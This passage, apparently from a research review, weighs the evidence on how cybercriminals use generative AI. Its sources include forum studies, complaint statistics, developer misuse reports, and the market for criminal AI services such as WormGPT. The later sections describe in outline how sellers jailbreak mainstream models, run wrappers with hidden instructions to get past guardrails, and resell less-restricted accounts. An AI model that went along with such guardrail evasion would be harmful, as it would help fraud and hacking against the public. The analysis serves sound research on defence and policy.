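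Monthly counts also depend on how busy the forum is. Across the nine communities, members wrote from about 250 to 7,500 posts and comments a month. If twice as many people post, mentions of AI will tend to double even if nobody has become more interested in it. The share of each month's content that mentions AI would be a better measure, and the share of active accounts that mention it would be better still.

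The researchers also compared how many comments posts about AI and posts on other subjects received after the release. There was no real difference in the hacking community. In the stolen-data communities, the median post about AI drew eight comments and the median post on other subjects drew four. Sundriyal and colleagues interpret this as novelty, since AI was still an unusual subject there but had become ordinary among the hackers. This is plausible, but it rests on 29 posts, and a long thread may be an argument about whether what the post describes works at all.

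### How long a technique takes to arrive

The execution community first mentioned AI in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the extraction community first mentioned it in February 2025, 27 months after the release. Sundriyal and colleagues offer these delays as a preliminary estimate of how much warning investigators might get by watching the upstream communities. If that estimate were right, banks would have more than a year to prepare for each new technique.

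But a community that rarely mentions AI will probably have a late first mention however fast the technique spread. The execution community has only three mentions. If each fell at random in one of the 38 months, the chance that all three fell in the last 20 is (20/38)³ = 0.15. An 18-month wait is therefore unremarkable and can't show that the technique took that long to spread.

The evidence for the extraction delay looks stronger. If its five mentions were independent, the chance that all of them would fall in the last 11 months would be (11/38)⁵ = 0.002, or about one in 500. But the community had no posts that mentioned AI after ChatGPT's release, so all five mentions must be comments, and some may belong to the same thread. If one member brought up a chatbot and four others replied, the five comments count as one event, with a chance of 11/38, or 0.29. If they came from two threads, the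 chance is 0.08. The researchers would need to check how many threads the comments came from before giving this delay much weight.

Even a reliable delay would not show that know-how had passed from one community to the other, because a launderer could have heard about ChatGPT on the news. To establish diffusion, an analyst would need to trace something more specific than a product name, such as a distinctive set of instructions, from the community where it first appeared to a later one. The evidence would be stronger if the same account had posted in both places, or if a member had linked to the original.

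### Bridgers

Sundriyal and colleagues looked for people who could carry techniques between communities. They call a forum user who is active in three or more stages of the fraud script a bridger. The 4,468 bridgers made up 8.8 per cent of all accounts but wrote 48.4 per cent of all posts and comments. About 72 per cent of accounts appeared in only one stage. The median time between a user's first and last contribution was 206 days for bridgers and less than a day for other users.

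Part of this contrast follows from the definition. A user must write at least three times to be active in three stages, and the median non-bridger wrote only twice. People who write a lot also have more chances to post somewhere new. Bridgers averaged about 40 posts and comments each and other users about four, so a fairer comparison would match bridgers with equally active members who stayed in one stage. If the bridgers' threads still introduced more new techniques, that would be stronger evidence that crossing between communities matters in itself.

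A third of bridgers posted only in the upstream communities, which cover hacking, stolen data and fraud methods, and never in the downstream ones for forged documents, banks or laundering. That leaves about 3,000 accounts that connected the upstream communities with at least one downstream community. Of these, 89 appeared in all three downstream stages, and they wrote 6.8 per cent of all posts. Sundriyal and colleagues see them as natural targets for the police.

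The researchers don't report how many of the 1,102 mentions of AI the bridgers wrote, or whether bridgers were the first to mention AI in each new community, but they could work out both from the usernames and dates they have. Their count may also miss some bridgers, because a careful offender who uses a separate account for each community will look like several specialists.

### Do the communities share members?

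Researchers also ask whether the same people work at different stages of fraud. The execution and extraction communities had 259 accounts in common. To judge whether that is a lot, researchers compare the real forum with a null model, which is a random forum whose members have no preference for particular combinations of communities.

Sundriyal and colleagues compared the real forums with 500 shuffled versions, which kept the number of communities each account belonged to but reassigned the communities at random. The execution and extraction communities shared 259 accounts, far fewer than the average of about 892 in the shuffled versions, so the researchers conclude that bank attackers and launderers are separate groups of specialists. Upstream, the acquisition and technique communities shared 9,226 accounts, far more than the 2,892 in the shuffled versions. The researchers describe the upstream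 stages as a tightly connected cluster.

Oddly, the expected overlaps for the 15 possible pairs of stages take only about three values: about 892 when both stages have one community, about 1,602 when one has one and the other has two, and about 2,895 when both have two. Community size seems to make no difference. The hacking community has seven times as many members as the banks community, yet both have almost the same expected overlap with extraction.

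If the shuffle gave every community an equal chance of receiving each member, the accounts' roughly 72,500 community memberships would be spread evenly, and each of the nine communities would end up with about 8,050 members. The banks community has only 2,065 members and the laundering community 3,478. Enlarging both this much would inflate the expected overlap and make the real overlap look small by comparison.

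A quick check is to compare the actual overlap between the two communities with the overlap their sizes alone would produce. Of the 50,761 accounts, 2,065 (about 4.1 per cent) posted in the execution community. If they were as likely as anyone else to post about laundering, they would also make up about 4.1 per cent of the 3,478 accounts in the extraction community, or 142 accounts. The actual number is 259.

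| Pair of stages | Shared accounts | Expected from the published shuffle | Expected from size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition and technique | 9,226 | 2,892 | 9,960 |
| Capability and technique | 4,362 | 1,600 | 7,589 |
| Identity and execution | 298 | 1,602 | 221 |
| Execution and extraction | 259 | 892 | 142 |

On this check both conclusions reverse. The downstream communities share more members than expected, and the upstream communities share fewer.

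This result isn't reliable either, because the calculation doesn't account for differences between users. Some people post all over the forum, which creates overlaps between small communities even if banking and laundering have no special connection. That could explain why 259 is higher than 142. For communities as large as Carding and Fraud, the calculation instead overestimates how many members they should share, because it includes the roughly 72 per cent of accounts that posted in only one community and so can't be part of any overlap.

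A better null model would fix both margins, meaning the number of communities each account belongs to and the number of accounts in each community. To build one, a researcher can find an account that posts in Banks but not in Fraud and another that posts in Fraud but not in Banks, then exchange those two memberships. Each swap leaves both margins unchanged. After many thousands of swaps, the combinations are random, and the researcher can count the overlaps.

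This would settle whether bank attackers and launderers overlap more or less than expected from the size of their communities and the habits of their members. Until someone does it, the claim that the downstream stages are separate populations is unproven. The published result for execution and extraction is more than 24 standard deviations below the average shuffle, but this doesn't help prove the claim, because the shuffled forums have the wrong community sizes. The bridger figures are unaffected because they are simple counts.

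### Checking against records of harm

Researchers need records from outside the forum to find out whether offending itself rose after ChatGPT's release. In *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, Luu and Samuel (2025) used two public reporting sites: AbuseIPDB, where system administrators report internet addresses that have attacked or spammed them, and Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams.

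Their method, interrupted time-series analysis, fits a straight line to the weekly reports before an event and another to those after it. The equation is

reports in week *t* = β₀ + β₁ × *t* + β₂ × (1 after the release, 0 before) + β₃ × (weeks since the release)

Here β₁ is the trend before ChatGPT's release, β₂ is the jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. The assumption is that the earlier trend would have continued without ChatGPT.

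The number of addresses reported on AbuseIPDB jumped by 1.12 million a week, to about 24 per cent above the earlier trend. Reports on Chainabuse jumped by about 722 a week, to roughly 76 per cent above trend. The weekly total on Chainabuse then also grew faster, rising by about ten more reports each week than it had before.

The number of reports in one week tends to be close to the number the week before, which makes the results of an ordinary regression look more certain than they are. Luu and Samuel therefore ran a second model that accounts for this, and for Chainabuse they also controlled for the price of Bitcoin. Both jumps still appeared, but the range of plausible values for Chainabuse widened from 416–1,028 extra reports a week to 58–1,342. The faster growth afterwards was no longer statistically significant.

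A more basic problem with the Chainabuse figures is that the study's data begin in January 2021, before the site launched. Circle's *Crypto Industry Leaders Champion Free Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool, Chainabuse* (2022), a press release from one of the site's backers, dates the launch to 18 May 2022, when the site held "hundreds of reports". The fitted line implies tens of thousands of reports before that date, so most of them must have entered the database later. They may have come from Bitcoinabuse.com, an older reporting site. In October 2023 TRM Labs (2023) announced that it had bought that site and combined its earlier reports with Chainabuse's.

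If so, the early part of the series may come mainly from one site and the later part from two. Chainabuse was also new in late 2022, and a new reporting site gets more reports as more people hear of it. Either could make scams appear to rise when only reporting had increased. This affects AbuseIPDB less because it was already established, but its numbers still depend on how many administrators use it and how many let their security software file reports automatically.

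Other events could also have caused the jump. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, went bankrupt less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, which gave scammers many worried customers to approach. Luu and Samuel warn that their method can't rule out such explanations. They could have tested for them by repeating the analysis with false release dates, to see how often a jump appears when nothing was released. They could also have added a comparison series, such as a type of attack that chatbots don't help with.

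The timing is also unusual for a spreading technique. In Rogers's model, adoption starts slowly because at first few people know about the innovation and fewer have tried it. The AbuseIPDB figures jump at the release and then stay roughly level. The equation may partly explain this, since it allows only a sudden jump and a change of slope, so a rise over several months could appear as a jump. But if offenders had needed those months to learn the new tools, reports should have kept rising as more of them learned.

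Neither site records whether an offender used AI, but some official bodies try to. According to Sundriyal and colleagues, the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. These figures measure AI misuse more directly, but they depend on victims recognising AI, and a victim usually cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote a well-written email.

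Researchers could learn more by following one technique through both kinds of record. Suppose instructions for writing refund letters with a chatbot first appear on Dread in March. An analyst could count the forum accounts that posted about trying them, and ask retailers for the refund claims they received over the same months. If claims with similar letters rose after March while other kinds of refund fraud stayed level, a new reporting site or a general rise in fraud would not easily explain the increase.

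## Judging whether forum members gain new abilities

An analyst who has traced a technique through a forum may know that 500 accounts have tried it, but not whether anyone can now do something they couldn't do before. Some will have given up after one attempt. Others will be saving an hour a week on work they already knew how to do. A few may have got past a skill barrier and now carry out a step of a crime script that they used to pay someone else to do.

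### Signs of a real gain

Members who adopt a tool benefit only if it makes offending easier, cheaper or more profitable. Posts seldom show this directly, so analysts usually have to infer it from indirect signs, each of which has other possible explanations:

| Sign | What an analyst would hope to see | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported successes | Members describe results that others can check | Boasting or advertising |
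| Repeatable guides | Newcomers follow the instructions and say they worked | Sellers who earn from the guide either way |
| A secondary market | People sell add-ons, set-up help or finished services | Scams aimed at other offenders |
| Changed prices | A job gets cheaper because more people can do it | A shortage of buyers |

Hughes and colleagues rely heavily on the third sign. They reason that if AI had greatly improved cybercrime, a side trade should have appeared by now, as one did around early hacking tools.

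Prices are hard to interpret without a rough idea of how much is being sold. If chatbots let more people write simple malware, its price should fall without a drop in sales. If both fall, buyers may have lost interest or learned to write the malware themselves.

### How Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB

The largest study to look for such signs used CrimeBB, the Cambridge archive of forum posts. The researchers searched it for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt", "model" and "vibe coding". (Vibe coding means telling a model in plain language what a program should do and paying little attention to the code it writes.) They included every thread on boards whose names matched a term, and any other thread with at least one matching post. This gave 808,526 threads. They then dropped threads that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, which left 97,895, the latest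 from 10 December 2025.

They chose threads for close reading in three ways:

| Method | Threads |
|---|---|
| Random choice, spread across forums and dates | 300 |
| Random choice, spread across topics that software had identified | 300 |
| Choice by a language model | 2,603 |
| **Total** | **3,203** |

The software in the second row groups threads with similar content. It found 122 topics, and the researchers picked out the 11 about AI. When they checked it on six boards devoted to AI, they found it had failed to place 43.7 per cent of the threads in any topic. Its monthly counts therefore show whether interest in AI is rising or falling better than they show how much interest there is.

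Two researchers read the 3,203 threads and sorted what they found into themes. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours browsing the copied forums as a member would see them.

### Why the language model's selection misled

For the third sample, the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to classify all 97,895 threads, which took four days. They prompted it to sort the threads by whether members were describing a barrier that vibe coding had helped them overcome, a change in how they worked, their own use of vibe coding, vibe coding in general, or something else ("other"). The model classified 95,292 threads, or 97.3 per cent, as "other".

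The 97.3 per cent figure doesn't measure the share of forum members who don't use AI. Words like "model" and "prompt" bring in threads that have nothing to do with AI, such as one about a model of phone. The categories cover only coding, so a thread in which a romance scammer described writing messages with a chatbot would belong under "other". The figure also counts threads rather than people, and an AI user may start many threads or none at all.

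About a fifth of the threads the model selected were irrelevant, and it almost never chose the right category for the rest. The researchers don't report how many relevant threads it missed. If 5 per cent of the "other" threads described some use of AI, that would be nearly 4,800 threads, almost twice as many as the model selected. Counting the threads that described AI use in the random sample of 300 would have given a rough estimate, but the paper doesn't include that count.

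This failure is instructive because the selection looked good. Its threads were longer, more detailed and more obviously relevant than the random ones. But they were mostly about vibe coding, because the prompt had asked for that, and the random samples included more common uses of AI that the selection missed entirely. The researchers concluded that such a tool "can largely only give you what you already know to ask for".

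Even so, 81 per cent of the threads in the close-reading sample came from this selection. The researchers knew about this bias and allowed for it, and the extra reading must have helped. But they don't report how many threads supported each finding, so the findings are best treated as the judgement of experienced readers.

### Little help for beginners, some for coders

Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used dark AI products to learn hacking or to build working tools. Most posts about these products asked for free access or speculated about the future. Members said that users of ordinary chatbots had to know enough to notice mistakes. Otherwise, one explained, "you won't know what part of the code broke". (The researchers altered all quotations to protect members' identities.) When someone posted a chatbot-assisted method for disguising malware, a more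 experienced member dismissed it, saying that a threat analyst facing such competition could finish the day's work in an hour.

Beginners could also more easily download one of the many ready-made scripts on forums, which sellers often give away once they become less effective. That left them little reason to try to get a worse tool from a chatbot. So even a model that wrote excellent code might not have changed much, because most beginners were not held back by a lack of code.

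People who could already program benefited modestly. One member had spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Like most of the success stories, this had no obvious connection with crime. Skilled members used chatbots much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets, and checking the results used up some of the time they saved. A few worried that their own skills were fading. Up to the end of 2025, the researchers saw no credible account of a member using a model to find a new software vulnerability.

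They acknowledge that successful users may have kept quiet, but argue that AI was the most fashionable subject on the forums, and anyone with a working method could have gained status or customers by showing it. This argument is reasonable for methods that a seller can profit from sharing, but weaker for methods that stop working once defenders hear of them.

### Spam, bots and romance scams

Uptake was clearest among people who earn very small amounts many times over. Some fill websites with text to attract visitors and advertising money. One member described having a model turn each entry in a directory of local doctors into sentences, which produced hundreds of pages. Others sold e-books that ChatGPT had largely written. These schemes needed automation to be worthwhile even before chatbots existed, so a tool that produces large amounts of passable text suited them well.

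People who run networks of fake accounts used AI to make the accounts look less automated, but most of their know-how is older than the models. They had already learned to keep platforms from noticing them by adding random delays, starting slowly and mixing in human activity. Models gave them one more way to do this, by varying the wording.

Romance scammers used AI to talk to more people at once and to deceive a few people more convincingly. One member claimed to answer customers in a cloned voice and to make a video call with a fake face when someone was hard to convince. Others doubted that many could copy such success. One member guessed that if 5,000 people on the forum tried to run an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

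Discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined steadily. The researchers think the methods had started to work and no longer needed discussing. But they treat silence about AI-assisted hacking as a sign that it wasn't working. The two readings are compatible, because only the spammers shared methods and results for a while before going quiet.

Adopting AI did not always increase members' income. From 2024, members who ran advertising websites complained that they were earning less because people were asking chatbots or reading Google's AI summaries instead of visiting sites. Many responded by producing more pages, but someone who makes ten times as many pages still earns less if each page brings in a twelfth of what it used to. Romance scammers reported a similar problem, as some potential victims now preferred a chatbot's company and others had become suspicious of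 anyone who sounded like one. A few members concluded that they could charge more for real human attention because it had become scarce.

### Learning from people

Many forum members did not want a chatbot as a teacher. They resented the long AI-written explanations that others posted to build a reputation. "I come here for human interaction," one wrote. When a forum's owner introduced an official chatbot, members complained that nobody had asked for it.

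This fits Sutherland and Akers's social learning theory, but forums are a biased place to test it. Beginners who are happy to learn from a chatbot have less reason to join a forum, so they are less likely to appear in CrimeBB. Members did complain that traffic was falling. Researchers would have to interview offenders or examine arrested people's devices to find out whether some newcomers now learn alone.

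### Coding assistants from January 2026

The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026, adding 77,395 threads that contained their search terms, for a total of 175,290. That is about 11,000 new threads a month over seven months, compared with about 2,600 a month before. The researchers don't discuss this fourfold increase, and a change in how they collected the threads could account for some of it.

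From January, members took up Anthropic's Claude for vibe coding in large numbers, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They mostly used it for the ordinary programming that any online business needs. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it, and more members ended up with programs they couldn't maintain. A typical poster announced a finished AI-assisted project, then complained that nobody would pay for it. Members also reported falling prices for software work and fewer freelance jobs. Hughes and colleagues conclude that coding assistants had become a new baseline that gave nobody an advantage, and that only skilled people used them effectively.

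The evidence allows a less reassuring interpretation. Someone who completes a program they couldn't have written before has gained an ability, even if the program doesn't sell. If freelancers are losing work because their customers now write their own code, those customers have gained an ability too. The forum posts don't establish how often either happened, but poor earnings among programmers don't prove that AI has failed to help anyone else.

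The sample is also narrower than the earlier one. A language model had selected 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read, and only the other methods had found the remaining 27. The extension is therefore a reasonable guide to coding in 2026 but a much poorer one to spam and romance scams, which the model's selection missed the first time.

Signs of a secondary market began to appear in 2026. Hughes and colleagues saw members asking for and advertising "skills", which are packaged instructions for AI agents. *AI in the underground*, an analysis by the security company Sophos, reports more offers since January to hire or work with people who can use AI for crime, including advertisements for prompt engineers. These signs suggest that offenders expect AI to be worth paying for and that many still can't use it well without help.

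### Doubt and fear on more selective forums

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, which have many beginners. Dupont and colleagues studied 163 conversations from January to July 2025, containing 2,264 messages by 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. Of these conversations, 73 came from XSS and Exploit, which, unlike the forums in CrimeBB, admit members by invitation or after vetting. The researchers rated 32 per cent of the conversations as technically advanced, 28 per cent as intermediate and 40 per cent as basic.

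Members were curious about AI, but their conversations contained more plans and questions than results. The most common theme, at 24.4 per cent, was how to use mainstream AI products for crime, and about half of that concerned ways to get around the guardrails. In March 2025, members of Exploit asked for a section devoted to AI, and the administrators created one. The researchers also identified a theme of learning, which would have been especially useful for judging skill, but they left it out of the article because it came up less often.

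Half of the concerns on these forums were doubts about whether AI worked. Members described AI-written code as unreliable and thought claims about automated hacking were inflated. Their doubts may not be impartial. One programmer argued that AI lacks the original thinking that good malware requires, then admitted that he was probably trying to protect his job. A year later, Sophos found the same worry about their jobs among hackers on underground forums (Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*).

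Others feared exposure. They assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and one advised treating every new chat as a summons to the police station. They also suspected that criminal AI services might be traps or might secretly copy whatever their customers stole. These fears made up only 3.2 per cent of the discussion. The published percentages are all multiples of 0.4, which would fit a total of 250 coded passages, so 3.2 per cent may be just eight passages. Fear is probably more common than this figure suggests, since the most cautious offenders are unlikely to discuss their caution in public.

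Like the third CrimeBB sample, these conversations were found by an AI tool, so the search could easily have missed a thread in which AI played a minor part in a successful fraud.

### What developers see

The developer of a hosted model has evidence that forums lack, because its records include users who never mention the model to anyone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including hacking and fraud. The operations include a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the report concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals, which is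 close to the opposite of what Hughes and colleagues found.

Anthropic had earlier studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3 per cent) had used AI to make malware or other offensive tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that orchestration, the ability to organise many pieces of AI work into one operation, separated the high-risk users from the low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer did.

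These records avoid the problem of boasting, but they have a selection problem. The 67.3 per cent figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and banned, so it can't show how many offenders use AI or how many tried and failed. A request for malware also doesn't show whether the user could have written it unaided. To measure a gain in ability, an investigator would need to know what the same person could do before using AI.

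The two bodies of evidence conflict less than their conclusions do. A handful of well-documented cases is enough to prove that some people can now mount attacks that would once have needed a team. Hughes and colleagues asked whether ordinary forum members can do so, and a few striking cases are little evidence of that. Orchestration may also be a skill that beginners lack. It resembles what experienced forum members said a user needs, which is to know what to ask for and how to break up a task.

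### What the FBI counted

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $893,346,472. These made up 2.2 per cent of all complaints in 2025 and 4.3 per cent of the money lost. The average AI-related loss was about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints.

That doesn't mean AI makes a fraud twice as profitable. According to the trade publication PPC Land, $632 million of the losses came from investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI. The average loss across all investment complaints was about $118,500.

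PPC Land also notes that the FBI applied the label only where the complainant had mentioned AI. The figure therefore misses victims who didn't recognise AI, and it could include people who lost money in a bogus scheme that promised profits from AI trading, where the offender needed no AI. 2025 was the first year in which the FBI published such a figure, so there is no earlier one to compare it with.

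The count makes it hard to argue that AI plays no part in serious fraud, but it doesn't show who gained an ability. A large scam company in Southeast Asia that uses a model to write its messages may cause thousands of complaints without any beginner learning anything. The count and the forum evidence agree in one respect, since both suggest that AI has been most useful for crimes of deception.

### Could the forums be missing it?

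Perhaps the people who gain most belong to closed professional groups. Hughes and colleagues accept this possibility for corporate fraud. They saw plenty of interest in faked voices and video but almost no practical discussion of using them against companies, and they suspect that more organised groups do this work. The vetted forums studied by Dupont and colleagues offer a partial check, and their members were also sceptical. But those conversations ended in July 2025, before coding assistants became widespread on the open forums, and partners may share things in private chats that they would not post even on a vetted forum.

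Successful offenders may also keep quiet. Sophos thinks that some are testing AI without joining the discussion. But secrets on these forums tend not to last, because sellers release methods once they lose value. A technique that worked well in 2023 should have leaked by now. The absence of such leaks is therefore fairly good evidence that early chatbots did not transform hacking, but much weaker evidence about methods that depend on models from 2026.

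Telegram is a larger gap because neither study analysed its channels. Hughes and colleagues concede that communities may have moved there, or to Discord and YouTube, but they expect that a real breakthrough would have spread back to the forums, since many people use both. That seems likely for a popular trick, but less likely for a service whose customers never need to leave Telegram.

Movement between platforms can also distort the forum figures. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI-related discussion grew by 45 per cent and mentions of ransomware fell by 49 per cent on 16 underground forums that Bitsight, a security company, followed from February to August 2026. Talk of AI therefore almost tripled relative to ransomware. But part of that change probably came from ransomware groups moving to closed channels or losing their sites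 to the police, which would raise AI's share of the conversation without anyone taking up AI.

Security companies and AI laboratories have their own interests. A company that sells protection benefits when customers are worried. Dupont and colleagues mention a report from MIT's business school, quickly discredited by security professionals, which claimed that AI was behind 80 per cent of ransomware. When a laboratory describes how criminals misused its model, it admits a failure but also advertises how capable the model is and how closely the laboratory watches for abuse.

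A vendor's commercial interest alone is a poor reason to dismiss its findings. According to Sophos's announcement *The 2026 Sophos Active Adversary Report is out*, the report found no AI-driven "sea change" in more than 600 incidents that Sophos staff had handled. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that attackers were using AI to speed up routine tasks and, contrary to expectations, had not embraced fully autonomous hacking. Both findings deserve extra weight because more alarming ones would have helped the companies sell their products.

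Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, found 38 posts about AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, according to CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026). This count needs more support as evidence that forum members are gaining new abilities. The 39-fold rise could reflect a rush of new products, but a few sellers repeating the same advertisement could also produce it. The count also doesn't measure sales or successful attacks.

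Academics have leanings too. Hughes and colleagues are openly critical of the AI industry's claims, and they note that much of their work depends on how they interpreted the posts. When their study came out, the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* quoted their message to industry as "don't panic yet". They considered badly secured AI agents inside legitimate companies a more pressing danger than criminals' own use of AI.

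### What models can do and what members do with them

Models now find software flaws in large numbers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it publicly. Anthropic judged that the model could find flaws and combine them into attacks about as well as highly skilled human researchers. Sophos watched established forum members discuss the news, some with excitement and some with disbelief. None of them could try the model, so the discussion was evidence of their interest, not of new abilities.

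Hughes and colleagues argue that laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide to crime, because experts with good equipment can achieve things that forum members can't. They also point out that offenders may have no use for a sophisticated attack when an old script will do. The first argument weakens as models improve, because users need to know less when an agent plans and carries out its own search for flaws. The second still holds for many offences. For example, a new way into a computer won't help a fraudster who lacks bank accounts to receive stolen money.

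The most recent forum evidence shows members starting to experiment with such agents. In Bitsight's data, mentions of agents and related technology rose by 67 per cent between February and August 2026. One member showed an agent finding a memory flaw in a program and drafting a plan to exploit it. Another had used a browser-operating agent to break into a company's account on Notion, a service for storing notes and documents. A seller claimed that an automated hacking tool had made 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight couldn't verify the number, and a "finding" might be anything from a serious security flaw to an out-of-date program. Members of the more elite forums were using "vibe coding" as an insult for people who relied on AI without understanding the code.

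Reports from the autumn describe both old and new methods. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes criminals sharing prompts, tools and access to expand existing kinds of fraud, much as Hughes and colleagues found. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which criminals used autonomous agents to run attack campaigns. Some offenders may well be running such campaigns while most forum members are still producing spam.

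The CrimeBB data end in July 2026 and Bitsight's in August, so neither covers what members have done with the models released since. If more members are learning to find flaws, more people should be selling previously unknown flaws, and at lower prices. Newcomers with no record of technical work should also start posting flaws they have found that other members can confirm. A steady run of such posts from different accounts would be hard to explain as advertising, though a single post would prove little.

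## How know-how is turned into tools and paid services

A forum member who can't get a chatbot to write malware may be able to pay someone who can. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) follows a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim. In March, Trim posted a free guide to getting Anthropic's Claude to help with malware, saying he was new to the forum and wanted to earn members' trust. By June, he was marketing AI Pentest Checker, a tool he said could scan a website for security flaws and write a report in under ten minutes.

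Readers of the guide have to understand the methods, practise them and judge the results. Whenever Anthropic closes a gap, each reader has to find another. Users of the tool only have to enter a web address, and Trim can repair the tool once for everybody.

With crime-as-a-service, one person has the skill to build a tool, and customers can use it without having that skill themselves. But customers learn little from a finished tool, so if it stops working, they are barely more capable than before they bought it. A guide, by contrast, can keep circulating after its author has gone.

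### What sellers offer

| Form | What the buyer gets | What the buyer still has to know | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt | Text to paste into a chatbot | What to ask for, and whether the answer is any good | Model developer |
| Resold or stolen account | A login or access key | Almost everything except how to get an account | Model developer, the account's real owner |
| Wrapper | A site or bot that passes requests to someone else's model | Whether the answer is any good | Model developer, web host, payment company |
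| Self-hosted open-weight model | A chatbot on machines the seller owns or rents | Whether the answer is any good | Web host, payment company |
| Full service | A working tool with updates and support | How to carry out the rest of the offence | The seller's suppliers, police |

Prompts are so easy to copy that sellers can't charge much for them. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found two early prompt products on sale for ten of the tokens that Hack Forums members use as currency.

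Accounts sell for more, and the price depends on what they allow. Ordinary access sells at a steep discount. According to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access*, one reseller can charge 5 to 15 per cent of the official price because it pools cloud accounts that come with free credit. Its operator can read every prompt customers send, so forum members' fear that AI services spy on them has some basis. Many buyers of cheap access aren't criminals. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes software developers in China who buy access to Claude through middlemen, for as little as a tenth of the usual price, because they can't get it directly.

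Accounts with fewer restrictions cost much more than ordinary ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both run schemes that give vetted security professionals more freedom to ask about hacking. ReliaQuest, a security company, watched a forum member advertise such accounts at $140 and then raise the price in steps to $600, citing high demand. Another member claimed to have paid $500 for one. These are only asking prices and an unverified claim, but they suggest that guardrails are an obstacle for some offenders, who will pay extra for fewer restrictions while computing power itself sells for a fraction of its list price.

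A wrapper is a thin interface over someone else's model. The customer types a request, the wrapper adds hidden instructions meant to get round the model's guardrails, and the model's developer unknowingly supplies the answer. In February 2025 an account called "keanu" posted a wrapper for xAI's model Grok on BreachForums, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*.

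Sellers who run an open-weight model themselves no longer need a developer to tolerate what they do, and they have many models to choose from. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 "uncensored" models, one with over 19 million installs, and found such models inside hundreds of malicious applications. SiliconANGLE reports that in July 2026 the security company ThreatDown counted only models whose publishers openly label them as uncensored or something similar, and found 6,644, which together had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. The install and download figures don't show how many people misuse these models, because one person can download a model many times and many people want an uncensored model for fiction or role-play.

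At the top of the market, sellers offer subscriptions with private support channels. Rapid7 found that entry-level products cost a few dozen dollars, while professional ones can cost thousands. Buyers of professional products pay for a reliable operator and a tool that works with their other criminal software. One well-known example is Xanthorox. According to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, its seller announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and advertised it on darknet forums four months later. Rapid7 considers its marketing ambitious and its abilities still uncertain.

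### WormGPT and the decline of dark AI

WormGPT made dark AI famous. Its seller announced it on Hack Forums in March 2023 and released it that June, charging €100 a month, €550 a year or €5,000 for a private installation, according to Sancho and Ciancaglini of Trend Micro. By August the creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, was adding his own restrictions because customers were trying to make ransomware and phishing scams, Krebs on Security (2023) reported. He shut the service down the same month, blaming the publicity.

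WormGPT seems to have earned about $10,000 to $12,000 in under two months, not the $28,325 that Lin and colleagues reported. They traced 84 payments to its cryptocurrency addresses, the last on 12 September, totalling 0.241 Bitcoin and 2.41 ether. A Bitcoin cost between about $25,000 and $30,000 that summer, so the Bitcoin payments were worth around $6,500. Lin and colleagues valued them at $26,783, roughly the price of one whole Bitcoin, and they seem to have made the same mistake with the ether. The corrected total is some $130 a payment, close to the price of a month's subscription.

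Other sellers copied the idea, and until late 2024 they advertised new products on most of the major forums. But Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of dark AI had been falling since early 2024, as members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. Even WormGPT had fewer than 25 threads about it at any one time.

Hughes and colleagues describe one much-publicised product, which they don't name. In the second quarter of 2024, people who said they had developed it admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". It ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model that anyone could download. The developers complained that journalists had made it sound dangerous, when a jailbroken ChatGPT would give equal or better results.

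The WormGPT name stayed in use after the original product ended. Rapid7 examined recent tools with that name and found that they share no code with the original and are often wrappers around Grok or Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Some of the decline on open forums may also be due to sellers moving elsewhere, since many now use Telegram, vetted forums or ordinary websites.

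### 212 services and eight models

In 2023, Lin and colleagues made the first systematic study of this market. They searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 25 that advertised criminal chatbots, for 14 services. They also found 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate sites where anyone can set up a custom chatbot. They tested whether each project would produce malicious code, a phishing email or a scam website.

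The researchers identified what 205 of the 212 products ran on and found only eight models. GPT-3.5 alone powered 174 of the free projects. The researchers' figures add up to 186 products that used OpenAI's models, or about nine in ten of the 205.

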